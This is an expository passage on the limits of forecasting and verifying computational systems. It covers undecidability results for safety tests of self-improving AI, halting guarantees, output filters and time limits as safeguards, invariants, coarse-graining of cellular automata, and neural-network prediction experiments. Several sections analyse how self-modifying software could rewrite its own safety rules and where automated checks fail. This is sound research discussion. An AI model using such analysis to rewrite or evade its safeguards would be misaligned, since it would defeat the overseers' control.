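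Statistical tests also have limits. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers an endless series of proposed changes, in which the test approves a dangerous change at step n with probability δₙ and a beneficial one with probability TPRₙ. The sum of all the δₙ should be finite, which leaves a positive probability that the test never approves anything dangerous. If δₙ is 1/n², the sum is about 1.64, but if δₙ is 1/n, the sum is infinite. The sum of all the TPRₙ should be infinite, so that improvement never stops. The paper proves that some kinds of test can't meet both conditions, with its strongest result for risks that shrink like a power of n, and gives constructions that can. Unlike Theorem 1, these results concern error rates over a distribution of proposals, so a single program designed to defeat the test isn't enough to prove them.

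### How far the theorems reach

Theorems 1 and 2 are worst-case results about all programs. They show that each acceptance test or search procedure fails on some proposal, but not that a particular developer will ever come across that proposal. Moser and colleagues state that the theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful tests for restricted kinds of program.

The theorems also don't cover tests that consult people, because such tests aren't fully automatic procedures. Moser and colleagues conclude that developers should base some decisions on judgements from outside the automated loop. The theorems are compatible with this conclusion but provide no evidence that people would judge the changes more accurately.

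Zhang and colleagues argue that a program with full access to its own code can turn into any other program through a finite series of changes. In their proof, the program accepts every change and steps through all possible contents of part of its memory until that part contains the target program. Reaching a target of 1,000 bits this way can take about 2¹⁰⁰¹ changes. The argument shows that no part of the code, including any safety rules, is permanently protected from rewriting unless something outside the program protects it. But the proof relies on choosing a rule for making changes that leads to the target. A deterministic program with a given rule and starting state follows only one path, and the argument doesn't show that this path is hard to forecast.

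Judging a change and forecasting a system are separate problems. A perfect acceptance test would guarantee that each new version was better than the last, but it wouldn't let us predict what those versions would be. A system can also be easy to forecast even if its acceptance test is always wrong about the true score. For example, a short formula gives every program in the chain from p₀ to p₃, along with both scores, before any of them has run.

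## Proofs that some questions can still be answered

The undecidability proofs allow programs unlimited memory and time, and they concern methods that must work for every program. A forecaster who drops one of these conditions can often get an answer, but each restriction has its own drawback.

### Finite memory

A deterministic system with finite memory must eventually halt or repeat a state, so a checker can settle any question about it by running it. A system with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states, so anything that hasn't happened within 2ᵇ steps never will. Counting the steps takes about b more bits, so the checker needs only about twice as much memory as the system.

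The search can take too long, because each extra bit of memory doubles its length. At a billion steps a second, 2⁴⁰ steps take 18 minutes and 2⁸⁰ steps take 38 million years. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that decidability is of practical use only up to around 2⁸⁰ states. The number of states in a system with one megabit of memory is 2 to the power of 1,000,000.

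Gumbau Mezquita gives chess as an example. It has about 10⁴⁴ positions, so working backwards from the final positions would determine the result of perfect play, but going through every position once at 10¹⁸ per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ years. A faster method may exist for a particular system, but probably not for all of them. Many questions about finite systems are as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Unless P = PSPACE, which most researchers doubt, no method answers all these questions in polynomial time.

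### All finite systems at once

A question may be decidable for each finite system separately but undecidable for all of them together. For example, in the simulated population where a blue organism appears if and only if a machine M halts, M could be limited to N cells of tape and cut off if it needs more. A checker can then determine, for any particular N, whether a blue organism ever appears. But the statement "no blue organism ever appears, whatever N is" is true if and only if M runs forever, since a run that halts uses only finitely many cells. No program can decide all statements of this kind.

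Boris Trakhtenbrot proved a general version in 1950. It concerns first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all x" and "there is an x". A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations between them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no program can decide which first-order statements are true in every finite structure. The proof again starts from a machine M:

1. Let the objects stand for moments of time and for cells of the tape, each in order from first to last.
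2. Use relations to record M's internal state, the position of its head and the symbol in every cell at each moment.
3. Write a statement that the first moment is M's starting configuration, that each later moment follows from the one before by M's instructions, and that M halts at some moment.
4. If M halts, its whole run fits into a finite structure, which makes the statement true. If M runs forever, no finite part of its run contains a halt, so the statement is false in every finite structure.

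The negation is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if M never halts. If a statement is false in some finite structure, a program can confirm this by checking finite structures one by one, but no program can confirm every statement that is true in all of them.

Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem against Melo and colleagues, who recommend building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system that modifies itself may turn into a different finite system, so a safety guarantee would have to cover every system it could become. This is a fair point if the system can acquire memory without a known limit. But on a computer with fixed memory, every later version of the software is another state of the same finite machine, so the theorem doesn't apply and the obstacle is again the length of the search.

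### A fixed deadline

Any question about what happens by step T is decidable, even if the process has unlimited memory, because a forecaster can run it for T steps. If the process uses coin tosses, she can add up the probabilities of the runs in which the event occurs, as with a randomised acceptance test. The remaining limit is speed, which the complexity proofs address.

Developers can impose a deadline on software, as in the bounded acceptance tests for self-improving programs. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model ordinarily stops when it produces an end marker, which it might never do, so the surrounding software cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. Some reasoning systems also delay stopping by adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise end its reasoning. An agent that calls the model in a loop is not guaranteed to stop unless a counter limits the whole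 agent.

Melo and colleagues also propose making delay costly, with a score of

U(t, s) = R(s) − αe^(βt)

for reaching state s at time t. If no reward R(s) exceeds 100, and α = 1 and β = 0.1, the penalty is larger than any reward from step 47 onwards. This is a weaker safeguard than a counter. A counter stops the agent whatever it is trying to do, but the penalty works only if the agent really does choose its actions to maximise this score.

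A deadline also limits what the answer covers. If no blue organism appears by epoch one billion, one may still appear in the next epoch.

### Invariants

Some forecasts hold for all time and require no simulation. In the soup of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, every encounter begins and ends with two strings, so the number of strings never changes, no matter what evolves.

This is an invariant, a property that remains true throughout every run. To prove that a system always satisfies some claim P, one usually looks for an *inductive* invariant I, which *Inferring Inductive Invariants from Phase Structures* (2019) defines by three conditions:

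1. Every starting state satisfies I.
2. If a state satisfies I, so does every state that can follow it.
3. Every state that satisfies I also satisfies P.

In a hypothetical simulation, programs can rewrite themselves and one another and grow to any length. The simulation starts with 10 programs and a store of 90 tokens. Copying a program uses one token and is impossible when the store is empty, and deleting a program returns one token. Each copy is padded until it is longer than every earlier program, so new programs keep appearing as long as copying continues. Claim P is that the population never exceeds 100 programs.

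| Event | Programs | Tokens in the store | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs run and rewrite text | No change | No change | No change |
| A program is copied | +1 | −1 | No change |
| A program is deleted | −1 | +1 | No change |

The number of programs plus the number of tokens starts at 100, and no event changes this sum. Since the number of tokens can't be negative, there are never more than 100 programs. The proof covers every program that could evolve, because it uses only the effect of each event on these two numbers.

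Other questions about the same population are undecidable. Suppose one of the 10 programs runs a machine M, using its own text as the tape, and copies itself once if M halts. The other nine do nothing. An eleventh program then appears if and only if M halts. So no method can determine for every starting population whether there will ever be an eleventh program, even though the population will never exceed 100.

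The claim "at most 100 programs" is not itself an inductive invariant, because a state with 100 programs and 5 tokens satisfies it, and one more copy then violates it. That state never occurs, but the claim alone doesn't exclude it. For systems with finitely many true-or-false variables, a SAT solver (a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true) can check a proposed invariant. *Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory* (2022) explains that if a step can lead from a state that satisfies the property to one that doesn't, the solver returns that step as a counterexample. Someone then has to find a stronger property, such as the one that includes the tokens.

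Finding a usable inductive invariant can be impossible. Every system that always satisfies P has an inductive invariant, the set of all states it can reach, but this set may have no usable description. *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* (2018) considers systems of whole-number variables, with rules written in a simple language of sums and comparisons. Some of these systems always satisfy P but have no inductive invariant expressible in that language. The paper also proves that no program can decide which systems have one.

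Such gaps must exist, because no procedure can confirm every case in which a machine runs forever. If every such machine had an invariant that a program could check, a search through all possible invariants would confirm every case. Most of the five-state busy beaver deciders also searched for inductive invariants, in the form of sets of configurations.

### Choosing the system

Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but a designer can choose which programs to allow. Melo and colleagues suggest starting with a finite set of components that provably have a desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This produces an infinite set of systems that all have the property. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication, so any finite stack of layers halts.

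If such a network takes inputs of L bits, one can check its behaviour completely by trying all 2ᴸ inputs, but this is feasible only for small L. Melo and colleagues prefer a filter, in which a "judge" program checks each output and the system replaces any rejected output with a default answer that the judge accepts. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might produce 1.3, and a filter can force the result into the range from 0 to 1. The system's final output is guaranteed to pass the judge's check as long as both the network and the judge halt.

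The guarantee depends on how good the judge is, and Melo and colleagues see defining the judge as the main difficulty. They also stress that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned, since the same kind of filter could make a system provably misaligned.

Their claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable holds only if the inputs also have a limited size, as they do in their networks. For any machine M, one can write a program that takes any number t, runs M for t steps and returns 1 if M has halted and 0 if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever returns 1 means deciding whether M halts, which is undecidable in general.

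A designer can also make sure that every program halts by restricting the programming language. It is enough to fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts and to prevent programs from calling themselves. But any such language leaves out some useful programs. Suppose its programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and D is a program that takes n, runs program n on the input n and adds 1 to the result. D halts on every input, but its result for n always differs from program n's, so no program in the language computes the same function as D. So nobody can write an interpreter for the language in the language itself, because D could then be written in it too.

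Another option is to allow any program that comes with a proof of safety, much as a Gödel machine accepts only changes it has proved useful. Checking a finished proof is easy, but Gumbau Mezquita notes that this rule excludes safe actions whose proofs are longer than the checker allows.

### How much generality is lost

Gumbau Mezquita argues that every such restriction reduces generality, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. The argument applies Rice's theorem to changes in programs instead of to programs themselves. Suppose a fixed rule Φ turns each program into its next version. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no program can decide, for every program x, whether x and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe.

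The theorem correctly rules out a single method that works for all programs. It does not rule out a proof about a particular program's history, so the conclusion about lasting certification does not follow. For example, call a program safe if it halts on every input and always returns an even number. Let Φ run the current program on the input 0. If the result is a multiple of 4, the next version adds 4 to all the old outputs, and otherwise it adds 1. Φ turns the program that always returns 2 into one that always returns 3, which is unsafe, and it also meets the other conditions. But if the first program always returns 0, its successors always return 4, then 8, then 12, and so on. The program never stops changing, but every version is provably safe because it always returns a multiple of 4.

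Gumbau Mezquita also proves that tests of behaviour can miss danger at every stage. Suppose developers test version t on the inputs from 0 to t, and it behaves well on those inputs but badly on all others. Every version then passes its tests but is unsafe. The paper extends this conclusion to any verifier that eventually stops running, because no algorithm can inspect infinitely many outputs. But a proof based on the code can cover infinitely many outputs without inspecting them. For example, if a program's last instruction doubles a whole number and returns it, every output is even.

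Guaranteeing a system's behavior reduces its generality, but the loss can be limited. If software that rewrites itself freely runs behind a fixed filter and time limit that it can't alter, the guarantee holds through every rewrite. Such a system loses answers that take too long and good answers that the filter wrongly rejects.

### Typical programs

A forecaster may also accept a method that fails on a few programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, study Turing machines whose tape has a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves off that end, the run stops without counting as a halt. They prove that a simple method decides halting for a share of these machines that approaches 100% as the number of states n grows. The method runs a machine for up to n steps and checks whether it halts or its head moves off the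 tape before the machine repeats an internal state.

1. If n is large enough, nearly all machines enter a new state at each of their first k steps, for any fixed k.
2. Among all machines that reach a new state, half have an instruction there that moves the head left and half have one that moves it right. The head therefore moves as if a coin toss decided each step.
3. A random walk of this kind eventually falls off the left end with probability 1. Half of the walks do so at the first step, five eighths within three steps and 99% within about 6,400.

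The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because there is no edge for the machine's head to fall off. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) listed that case as open in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*. By contrast, they proved that in "optimal" programming languages, the share of programs on which a given method fails can't shrink to zero. A language is optimal if the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language.

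The reason is that H, the number of programs of up to n bits that halt, takes about n bits to describe. Someone who knows H can run all these programs until H of them have halted, and then print a string that none of them produced. No program of up to n bits prints this string, so a description of H can't be much shorter than n bits. A method that failed on only a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the programs would determine H to within about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and roughly n − d further bits would then give H exactly. So d must stay below some constant, which means the method must fail on at least a fixed fraction of the programs.

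Results about typical programs depend heavily on the programming language. Valmari's *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013) illustrates this with an invented language, SpaciousC++. A program whose first half is all spaces runs as ordinary C++, and any other program halts at once. Almost every program is therefore trivial to classify, but deciding whether the ones that run as C++ halt is as hard as before.

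Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, instead assume a probability distribution over running times. For any k, they can then calculate a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. This probability depends mainly on the assumed distribution. In one of their examples, a running time of i has probability at most a constant times 2⁻ⁱ, so T is only k plus a constant. With this distribution, a program that counts to a million and stops would soon have a tiny calculated chance of halting, although it is certain to halt.

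Calude and Stay's other main result concerns when a long-running program can halt. A program that halts also serves as a description of the time at which it halts. So if an N-bit program is still running after 2²ᴺ steps, ignoring a constant factor, it can halt later only at times with unusually short descriptions, and such times are rare. But for a 3,484-bit program they cite, which halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, this threshold exceeds 10²⁰⁹⁷ steps. They call such computations "hopeless" for most interesting conjectures.

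Programs that halt late are rare, but there can still be many of them. Let BB(j) again be the longest running time of any halting program of at most j bits. Bienvenu and colleagues show that after BB(n/2) steps, about 2 to the power of n/2 of the programs of up to n bits are still running but will eventually halt. For n = 100 this is around 10¹⁵ programs, a tiny share of the total. Reducing the share of such programs to 2⁻ᵏ takes roughly BB(k) steps. Most programs halt fairly soon or never, but because BB is not computable, no single program can calculate, for every k, how long to wait until the share of exceptions falls to 2⁻ᵏ.

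### Programs that evolution or people have selected

Neither result settles the question for evolved or designed programs, because selection favours unusual ones. In the proof by Hamkins and Miasnikov, the typical machine's head runs off the end of the tape before the machine repeats a state, so it never completes a loop. A program that copies a long text one symbol at a time needs a loop, so every member of a population of such replicators would be an exception to this typical behaviour.

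In a soup of 64-byte programs, the chance that a random string matches a given replicator is 2⁻⁵¹². A method that failed only on that string would work on almost all random programs, but if the replicator took over the soup, the method would fail on nearly every program in it.

People also select programs for their difficulty. They wrote the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture because nobody knows whether it halts. However, *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* (2021) cites observations by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler that hard cases of the halting problem rarely come up in practice, although this depends on how one encodes the problem. A forecaster who wants to use such a method on an evolving population needs to know how often it fails on the programs that selection produces there, and a proof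 about random programs can't establish that.

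## Experiments on coarse descriptions of cellular automata

Forecasters rarely need the exact state of a system. A weather forecast, for example, gives the temperature of a city, not the position of every molecule of air. Coarse-graining groups detailed states together and ignores the differences within each group. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether coarse-graining makes complicated processes predictable, using all 256 elementary cellular automata. They extended the work in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

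### The method

To coarse-grain an automaton with rule f:

1. Choose a block size N and cut the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection P, which assigns each of the 2ᴺ possible blocks to one of a smaller number of symbols. Replacing every block by its symbol gives a coarse row.
3. Look for a coarse rule g that does in one step what f does in N steps. For every starting row, it must satisfy

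P(fᴺ(row)) = g(P(row)).

Simulating N steps and then projecting must give the same result as projecting first and then taking one coarse step. If this holds for one coarse step, it holds for any number, so a forecaster who only wants the coarse row can discard the full row at the start.

With N = 3, the coarse automaton has a third as many cells and takes a third as many steps, so it needs a ninth as many updates. This reduces the work only by a constant factor. A larger saving is possible only if the coarse rule's outcome can be predicted without simulating every step.

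*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) objects that nobody can know whether such predictions will keep working for all starting rows and any number of steps, because this is an undecidable problem of induction. The objection is sound for regularities noticed only in simulations. But Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition must hold exactly, and a block's state after N steps depends only on that block and its two neighbours. For N = 3, checking all 512 combinations of three blocks therefore proves the condition for every row and all time.

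### From Rule 146 to Rule 128

In Rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111, and the resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with a single symbol, 1 for the block 111 and 0 for the other seven. The coarse rule is Rule 128, in which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1.

The reduction works because three 1s in a row can come from only one pattern. If 001 produced the leftmost 1, the next cell's neighbourhood would be 010 or 011, and that cell would become 0. If 100 produced it, the next cell's neighbourhood would have to be 001, and the cell after that would become 0. So the leftmost 1 came from 111, and by the same reasoning the whole triple came from five 1s. Five 1s require seven, and seven require nine. A block is therefore 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks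 are 111 now.

The same kind of projection doesn't work for blocks of two. The rows 00 11 00 and 01 11 01 both project to 0 1 0, but two steps later the middle block is 11 in one case and 01 in the other, so no coarse rule can give the right answer for both.

Rule 128 is easy to forecast because every stretch of 1s loses one cell at each end per step. In a random row of a million cells, the longest stretch of 1s is typically about 20 cells, so after about ten steps no three adjacent 1s are left and the coarse row stays all 0s. The random-looking pattern continues, but the coarse description gives no further information about it.

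The details of Rule 146 also have a shortcut, though the coarse-graining doesn't reveal it. Rule 146 differs from Rule 18 only in its output for 111, so the two behave identically once the long stretches of 1s have gone, and Moore and Pnin's fast parallel method covers Rule 18.

Israeli and Goldenfeld call lost detail relevant if it affects long-term behaviour and irrelevant if it doesn't. The reduction to Rule 128 loses relevant detail, because changing one block in the starting row can cause differences that spread without limit even though the coarse row stays the same. Rule 146 provides an example of irrelevant detail. With blocks of six cells, it has two pairs of blocks whose differences die out after a few steps. Merging each pair leaves 62 symbols instead of 64, which preserves the long-term behaviour but simplifies the description very little.

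### What the 240 successes consist of

Blocks of size N can be projected onto two symbols in 14 ways for N = 2, 65,534 for N = 4 and more than four billion for N = 5, leaving out the two projections that give every block the same symbol. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every projection up to N = 4. They also used a method that starts by merging two blocks and then makes any further mergers the condition forces. Trying every starting pair will find a coarse-graining if one exists at a given block size.

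In this way they coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, plus the versions of each with left and right swapped, 0 and 1 swapped, or both. They never found a simple rule that became complicated when coarse-grained.

The successes differ greatly in how much they tell a forecaster:

| Original automaton | Grouping | Coarse behaviour |
|---|---|---|
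| Rule 146 | Three cells: all 1s or not | Solid stretches of 1s shrink |
| Rule 105 | Two cells: equal or different | Rule 150, which has a shortcut |
| Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic | Two cells: no cars, one or two | Empty road, flowing traffic and jams |
| Rule 110 | Five cells: 01010 or anything else | Everything becomes 0 after one step |
| Albert and Culik's universal automaton | Two cells: four groups | Nothing ever changes |

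The reduction of Rule 184 keeps the information that someone interested in traffic would want. The reduction of Rule 110, which is universal, works only because the rule can't produce the pattern 01010. The middle 0 would have to come from 111, 100 or 000, and each of these gives the wrong value elsewhere in the pattern. The coarse forecast is therefore that 01010 will be absent from the next step onwards, whatever Rule 110 is computing, which Israeli and Goldenfeld call trivial.

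Most of the 240 successes are possible because the rule can't produce some block of cells. Assigning that block the symbol 1 and all others 0 gives a coarse rule that turns everything to 0. Of the 256 elementary rules, 226 have a missing block, so each has at least this trivial reduction at some block size. The other 30 can produce every block. Fourteen of these only add or copy cell values, sometimes swapping 0 and 1 as well, and their algebra provides a reduction. The remaining 16 are exactly the ones that Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't reduce.

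Rule 30 shows why some rules have no missing blocks. Changing the left-hand cell of the three always changes the result, so one can find a row that produces any desired block by picking the row's two rightmost cells freely, then working leftwards and choosing each cell to give the right value.

The figure of 240 is therefore a poor guide to how many rules are usefully predictable. Failure to coarse-grain a rule also does not reliably indicate complicated behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain Rule 154, which they class as simple, but they did coarse-grain Rule 110, which is universal.

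### Larger blocks

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that the 16 failures are due to limited computing power. They argue that the update table for blocks of N cells, though enormous, contains many regularities that a projection can use, because a short program can generate the table from the original rule. With blocks of two cells, they could project about a third of the elementary rules onto two symbols. For random automata with four symbols per cell, the same as the number of possible two-cell blocks, the success rate was about one in 16 million.

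Israeli and Goldenfeld also tested random rules with various numbers of symbols, and the share with a missing block approached 100% as the blocks grew. This supports their claim that almost all automata reduce at a large enough scale, but it gives no reason to expect reductions of Rule 30, which has no missing blocks. In another experiment, they excluded such trivial cases by requiring each coarse symbol to stand for half of the original symbols. The success rate still approached 100% for the most regular tables, but those tables came from an artificial generator, and they say they can't prove the same for real block tables.

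Later searches have found more coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 elementary rules that had no known one. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, found that the share of elementary rules with a coarse-grained form rises strongly with block size. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for every reduction from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new reductions, more than half of them to a rule that makes every cell the same. All 56 appeared at block sizes five and six, and none at seven. Song and Grochow left open how to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

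Finding a good grouping can take far more work than using it. Blocks of seven cells have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible projections onto two symbols, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 10²⁸ years. Song and Grochow's program can search blocks of this size on a laptop because it assigns symbols to blocks one at a time and backtracks as soon as the condition fails. The work still grows roughly tenfold with each extra cell, and it depends heavily on where the search starts. To reduce Rule 29 to Rule 51 with blocks of seven, one version of the program needed 1.35 million comparisons and another needed 241,000, but a search that happened to start with the block 1010101 needed only 60.

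Someone forecasting the soup of programs would face a much larger search. A single 64-byte program has 2⁵¹² possible states, so nobody could list the blocks, let alone the ways to group them. They would have to guess a useful grouping from experience or theory, as physicists usually do.

### Pockets of reducibility or a poor choice of variables

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility and undecidability are poor measures of physical complexity, because a system can have both and still be predictable at a coarse level. They treat the two terms as equivalent and take Rule 110's universality as proof of both, although universality doesn't establish irreducibility. Their examples do show that a universal automaton can have coarse features that are easy to forecast for all time.

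In one of Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples, each cell holds a letter and a digit, with the letters following Rule 110 and the digits following Rule 128. The combined automaton is universal, but a forecaster can easily predict the digits by ignoring the letters. Albert and Culik's automaton is a less artificial example. It has 14 states per cell and can imitate every other one-dimensional automaton, yet a coarse description can track three kinds of structure that stay in place forever. But this reduction depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the parts of the rule that Albert and Culik had left open.

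Such results are compatible with Wolfram's position. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, he holds that many irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, and he calls the resulting savings "superficial reducibility". In their example, Rule 110, a forecaster can drop the 21-cell blocks that do not appear after the first 21 steps from the update table, which shrinks it to about 3% of its size. The forecaster still has to compute each step in turn with the smaller table.

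The physicist Didier Sornette draws a stronger conclusion from the same experiments, arguing in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. Sornette's example is the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple ideal gas law. In an earlier chapter, *Prediction*, Sornette and Osorio (2010) say that with the right coarse-graining even Rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable". This overstates the result for Rule 110, which amounts to the absence of the sequence 01010.

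The gas law is a good reason to look for better variables before giving up on a forecast, but changing the variables also changes the question. Knowing the pressure doesn't help predict which molecule will hit a particular spot on the wall. Coarse questions aren't always easier, either. Whether a program ever halts is a yes-or-no question, but it is undecidable because the answer can depend on every detail of the program. Similarly, if an early accident in a soup determines which replicator takes over, the identity of the winner is a coarse fact that depends on a fine detail.

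Wolfram and Sornette can both accept every reduction in the table above. They disagree about how often the questions people care about fall within the predictable part. Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiments can't settle this because a rule counted as a success if any grouping worked, whether or not anyone would want the forecast. Sornette and Osorio acknowledge that the challenge is to find out how to coarse-grain and which level of description is best.

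### Training neural networks to jump ahead

Other researchers have kept the exact state as the target and trained neural networks to predict it many steps ahead. A four-layer network can process many cells in parallel but can do only a limited amount of work in sequence, so training it this way is an automatic search for a parallel shortcut. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) proposed the Game of Life as a test of whether networks can learn hidden intermediate steps.

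*Beyond Memorization* (2025) describes an experiment with rows of 20 cells, in which each cell's next value depends on five cells. There are about 4.3 billion rules of this kind, and the networks were tested only on rules that had not appeared in training. A network saw ten successive rows, from which it had to infer the rule, and then gave the row a certain number of steps later without writing out those in between. A four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, achieved the following results:

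| Steps ahead | Rows with every cell right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | Under 25% |
| 4 | Under 25% |

The high score for one step shows that the network could usually infer the rule, so its difficulty was applying the rule repeatedly. More layers helped with three steps, up to about 12 layers, but four-step accuracy remained poor even with 16. Making the layers wider helped little. When the network learned to write out every intermediate row, its accuracy exceeded 90% for up to four steps, but then it was simulating the automaton instead of predicting the later row directly.

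The same paper tested language models on a version of the task in which friends raise their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 70% of the time, whether it had to predict one step ahead or four. With 20 friends and a more complicated rule, no model reached 10%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Accuracy was lower for rules in Wolfram's class 3, which produce random-looking patterns, and class 4, which produce patterns with interacting structures. This drop doesn't measure irreducibility, because the classes are based on appearance and class 3 includes Rule 90, which has an exact shortcut.

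Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, tested neural networks on the Game of Life and 262,143 related rules, using an 8 × 8 grid with wraparound edges. After seeing eight frames, a network had to predict the next eight, and a prediction counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right. On unfamiliar rules, a standard network that predicted one frame at a time got 96.3% of cells right but only 18.9% of whole predictions. Even if each cell were right 99.9% of the time and errors were independent, about two in five predictions would contain a mistake.

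This network was already working step by step, so its failure is not evidence of irreducibility. It had trouble inferring the rule, and a redesigned network with only about 2,600 adjustable parameters made no errors on unfamiliar rules. A diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a prediction, provides a more relevant comparison. One such model got 42.2% of its predictions right when it worked on all eight frames of the Game of Life together. When Guo and Liu made it finish each frame before starting the next, its success rate rose to 99.9% with no further training. The same change made little difference for simulated billiards.

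In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) tested longer jumps with Rule 110. Their four-layer network read four unrelated rows of 24 cells, losing direct access to each row before reading the next. It then had to predict the first cell of each row after t steps of the rule. Accuracy fell rapidly as t increased. For t = 32, after training on nearly five billion symbols, the network got all four cells right only about 10% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Running each row through the layers twice raised the figure to about 20%, and three or four passes raised it above 30%.

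The gain from extra passes fits the idea that Rule 110 needs sequential computation, and Lee and colleagues point out that predicting it is P-complete. But P-completeness applies to rows of unlimited length. A row of 24 cells has about 16.8 million possible states, so a two-megabyte table could hold the answer for each and replace all 32 steps with one look-up. The network's failure therefore shows only that training didn't find a fast method, and Lee and colleagues limit their claims to a fixed amount of training.

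The same experiment with Rule 90 would be a useful control. On a row of 24 cells that wraps around, a cell's value after 32 steps of Rule 90 depends on only two of the starting cells. If the network learned this dependence quickly but failed on Rule 110, the number of steps alone could not explain the failure.

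## Experiments with evolving rules and self-improving agents

Every cellular automaton described so far keeps the same rule throughout. Biological evolution and self-improving software change their own rules as they go, and several research groups have built systems that do the same. Some are small enough to search completely, and others are working programs that take weeks to run.

### Organisms whose rules change

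*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, by Alyssa Adams, Hector Zenil, Paul Davies and Sara Imari Walker (2017), describes systems made of an "organism" and an "environment". The organism is a ring of w cells, each 0 or 1. It follows one of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules at each step, and the rule can change between steps.

With a fixed rule, a ring of w cells must repeat a state within 2ʷ steps. Adams and colleagues use this limit to define open-endedness for finite systems. They call an organism open-ended if it shows both unbounded evolution and innovation. It shows unbounded evolution if its sequence of states, or of rules, continues for more than 2ʷ steps without repeating. It shows innovation if no fixed elementary rule can produce its sequence of states from any starting row.

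"Unbounded" is a relative term here. If the organism and its environment are both rings of five cells, the two rows and the organism's rule have 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible combinations. A deterministic organism of this kind counts as unbounded after 32 steps without repeating, but it must repeat within 262,144 steps. The uncomputability theorem for open-ended evolution doesn't apply because it concerns infinite systems.

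Innovation doesn't make an organism hard to forecast either. Suppose the rule alternates between Rule 204, which copies the ring unchanged, and Rule 51, which swaps all 0s and 1s. If the ring starts as 001, its states are 001, 001, 110, 110, and then 001 again. No fixed rule can produce this sequence, because it would have to turn 001 into itself at one step and into 110 at the next. But the sequence repeats every four steps, so the ring will be 001 after a billion steps.

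Adams and colleagues compared three ways of changing the rule:

1. The rule depends on both the organism and the environment, which is a second ring with a fixed rule of its own. At each step, the simulation counts how often each triple of neighbouring cells occurs in the two rings. If a triple in the organism makes up at least as large a share there as in the environment, the organism's rule reverses its output for that triple.
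2. The rule depends only on the environment, a ring of eight cells. Its current row, read as a binary number, is the number of the organism's next rule.
3. The rule changes at random. At each step, each of its eight outputs flips with probability 1/2.

In one example of the first scheme, the organism follows Rule 30 and only the triple 101 is common enough. The output for 101 changes from 0 to 1, which turns Rule 30 into Rule 62.

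The organisms were three to seven cells wide. Two rings of three cells have about 4.2 million combinations of starting rows and rules, and two rings of seven have about 1.07 billion. The experimenters sampled 0.63% of the combinations at width 3 and 0.039% at width 7, or roughly 26,000 and 420,000 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs that were open-ended. Its figures for the first scheme are for an environment as wide as the organism.

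| Cells in the organism | Organism and environment | Environment only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

The first scheme, which uses state-dependent rules, produced the most open-ended runs only at width 7. Adams and colleagues prefer it because it compares only frequencies and so scales to an environment of any size. Larger environments also help. At width 7, an environment two and a half times as wide as the organism raised the share of open-ended runs from 1.06% to 5.34%. An eight-cell environment that drives the rules directly soon repeats itself, and the experimenters found no open-ended runs of this kind at width 8 or above. A larger environment would need a new way of translating its rows into rules.

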